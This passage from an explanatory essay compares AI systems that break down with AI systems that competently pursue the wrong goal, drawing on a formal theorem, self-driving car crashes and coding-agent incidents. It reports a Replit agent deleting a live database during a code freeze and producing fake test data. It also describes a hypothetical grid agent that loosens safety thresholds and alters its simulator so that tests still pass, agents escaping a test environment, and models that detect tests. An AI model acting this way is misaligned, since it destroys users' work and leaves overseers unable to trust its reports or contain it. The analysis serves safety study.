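The theorem is about objectives that somebody wrote down, but its proof doesn't depend on where the objective came from, so it would also apply to a goal that a system learned. The proof does assume that the system is never satisfied and that pursuing the goal uses up something people value. The CoinRun agent uses up nothing by running to the right, so the game experiments show that agents can learn proxies, but not that they learn the kind the theorem describes.

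The result also doesn't hold if the robot leaves the omitted features as they were, because every gain on the objective is then a real gain. People can also update the objective regularly, so that it always includes the features they would most value a little more of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this helps as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. In the recommendation example, people would stop the system midway, when a little more of any feature would be worth the same to them. But they would have to notice that well-being was falling, and the designers left well-being out of the objective because it was so hard to measure.

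### Whether competence is the danger

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, and that simple or random behaviour is safe. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

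They calculate how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [V·log₂(V/q) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Here V is the lowest value that counts as safe, and q is slightly more than the average value that results from maximising an arbitrary objective. The agent's chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome is at most p.

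If V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than the text of many novels. Marklund and colleagues envisage objectives of millions or billions of terabytes. The formula gives figures that large only if q is unimaginably small, meaning that arbitrary objectives almost never lead to anything people value. The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, though a second version allows for groups of similar outcomes.

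Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of specification gaming, which they call reward hacking, are benign. They also prove that a suitably limited agent can do better than no agent, even with an imperfect objective.

### Breakdowns that did serious damage

In this model, an agent that knows nothing does little harm. But real breakdowns are often partial, and the skills the agent keeps can make it dangerous.

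In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

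Whenever Uber's software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was walking into the car's lane. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its design allowed. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. The car was travelling at about 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

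The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Uber's poor safety culture contributed, and the company had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The crash wasn't purely a failure of learned rules, since the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions was part of the software's design. But the car could kill her because the rest of the system still worked well enough to keep it moving at 44 miles per hour. She would have been safer if the whole system had failed and stopped the car.

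In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a woman in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi ran over her and stopped, but misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision. It then pulled over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the car had failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Despite these errors, the taxi could still follow the rule of pulling over, which is sensible after most collisions.

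Coding agents can also do damage by carrying on after a mistake. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of his account, *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. Its next commands overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to restore them failed.

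In the same month, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr. It did this during a code freeze, when it had been told to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by SFist (2025) that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The agent told Lemkin it couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

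It's less clear that the Replit case was a breakdown. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. An agent that disregards an instruction may be confused, or it may be giving more weight to finishing its task than to the instruction.

### What determines the harm

Pursuing the wrong goal can cause only trivial harm. The agent that collected spare keys lost some time, and Gopher's unnecessary question delayed its user by a few seconds. The harm depends partly on how far the proxy diverges from the intended goal. An agent that collects too many keys still opens most of the chests, but DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent scored worse than random when it followed a misleading partner, because pursuing the proxy incurred penalties.

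The harm often depends more on what the system can affect than on how it fails. The game agents could only lose points, while the Replit agent had access to a live database. After the incident, Replit separated its development databases from the live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes limit what the agent can destroy when it fails, though they don't make it more competent.

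Such limits would also contain an agent with a wrong goal, unless it had the skill to get around them, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment. This is a good reason to think wrong goals are more dangerous in highly capable systems. A system that has lost its skills may get past a barrier by accident, but it won't keep looking for a way through.

Whether people can undo the damage may have little to do with the system. Lemkin and Gupta both lost data to a coding agent's commands, but only Lemkin got his back.

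The time until somebody stops the system matters as well. As a rough estimate,

harm = damage per copy per day × number of copies affected × days until someone stops them

Suppose one system breaks down and does damage at a rate of 100 units a day, but its owner stops it after an hour, so the total is about 4 units. Another system pursues a proxy and does only 1 unit a day, but nobody notices for a year, so the total is 365 units.

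How many copies of a system fail at once depends on whether they fail in the same situations. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each fails 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, about 10 are failing at any moment, and rarely more than 20. If they all fail in the same situations, usually none is failing, but 1 per cent of the time all 1,000 are. The average is the same in both cases, but backup copies help only when the failures are independent.

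Every copy of a system would have the wrong goal it learned in training, so the copies would tend to fail together when conditions changed in the same way. Copies can also break down in the same way. If the software in all of Uber's test cars discarded past positions as it did in the crash, any of the cars could have misjudged the same woman.

### Which failures people notice

Breakdowns tend to be visible because they disrupt things people already watch. A stuck robot stops working, and the owner of an empty database soon notices. After the crash in Tempe, Uber revised its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

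A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can look successful. If it has learned a proxy that scores well on the training measures, and people monitor it with the same measures after deployment, it may keep scoring well while doing worse at the intended goal. The CoinRun agent's failure was obvious only because the researchers still measured whether it collected the coin.

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The reward is at fault here, but an agent that had learned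 to pursue a proxy goal could produce the same misleading figures.

Some breakdowns are also hard to see. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, the software reported no faults and did not alert the operator when it held off braking. The Replit agent reportedly produced false test results and fake data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. Cruise reported that California's regulator suspended its driverless permits after the San Francisco accident, partly because the company had failed to disclose that its car had dragged the woman.

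The visibility of a breakdown mainly limits how often it recurs. Visibility doesn't protect the first victim, and it protects later ones only if somebody investigates and fixes the fault.

Testing before release could expose both kinds of failure while they are still harmless. But Bengio and colleagues write that such testing has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This mainly makes it harder to find systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, since telling a test from real use takes skill.

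The wrong-goal row in the table below includes cases where the reward may have been at fault, because the harm is the same either way. Both catastrophes are thought experiments.

| Kind of failure | Trivial | Serious | Catastrophic (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | A CoinRun agent gets stuck at an obstacle | Uber's test car kills a pedestrian | An AI system running a nuclear power plant gets distracted, and the plant melts down |
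| Competent pursuit of a wrong goal | An agent collects keys it can't use | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems | An agent makes a power grid look reliable until it suffers a catastrophic blackout |
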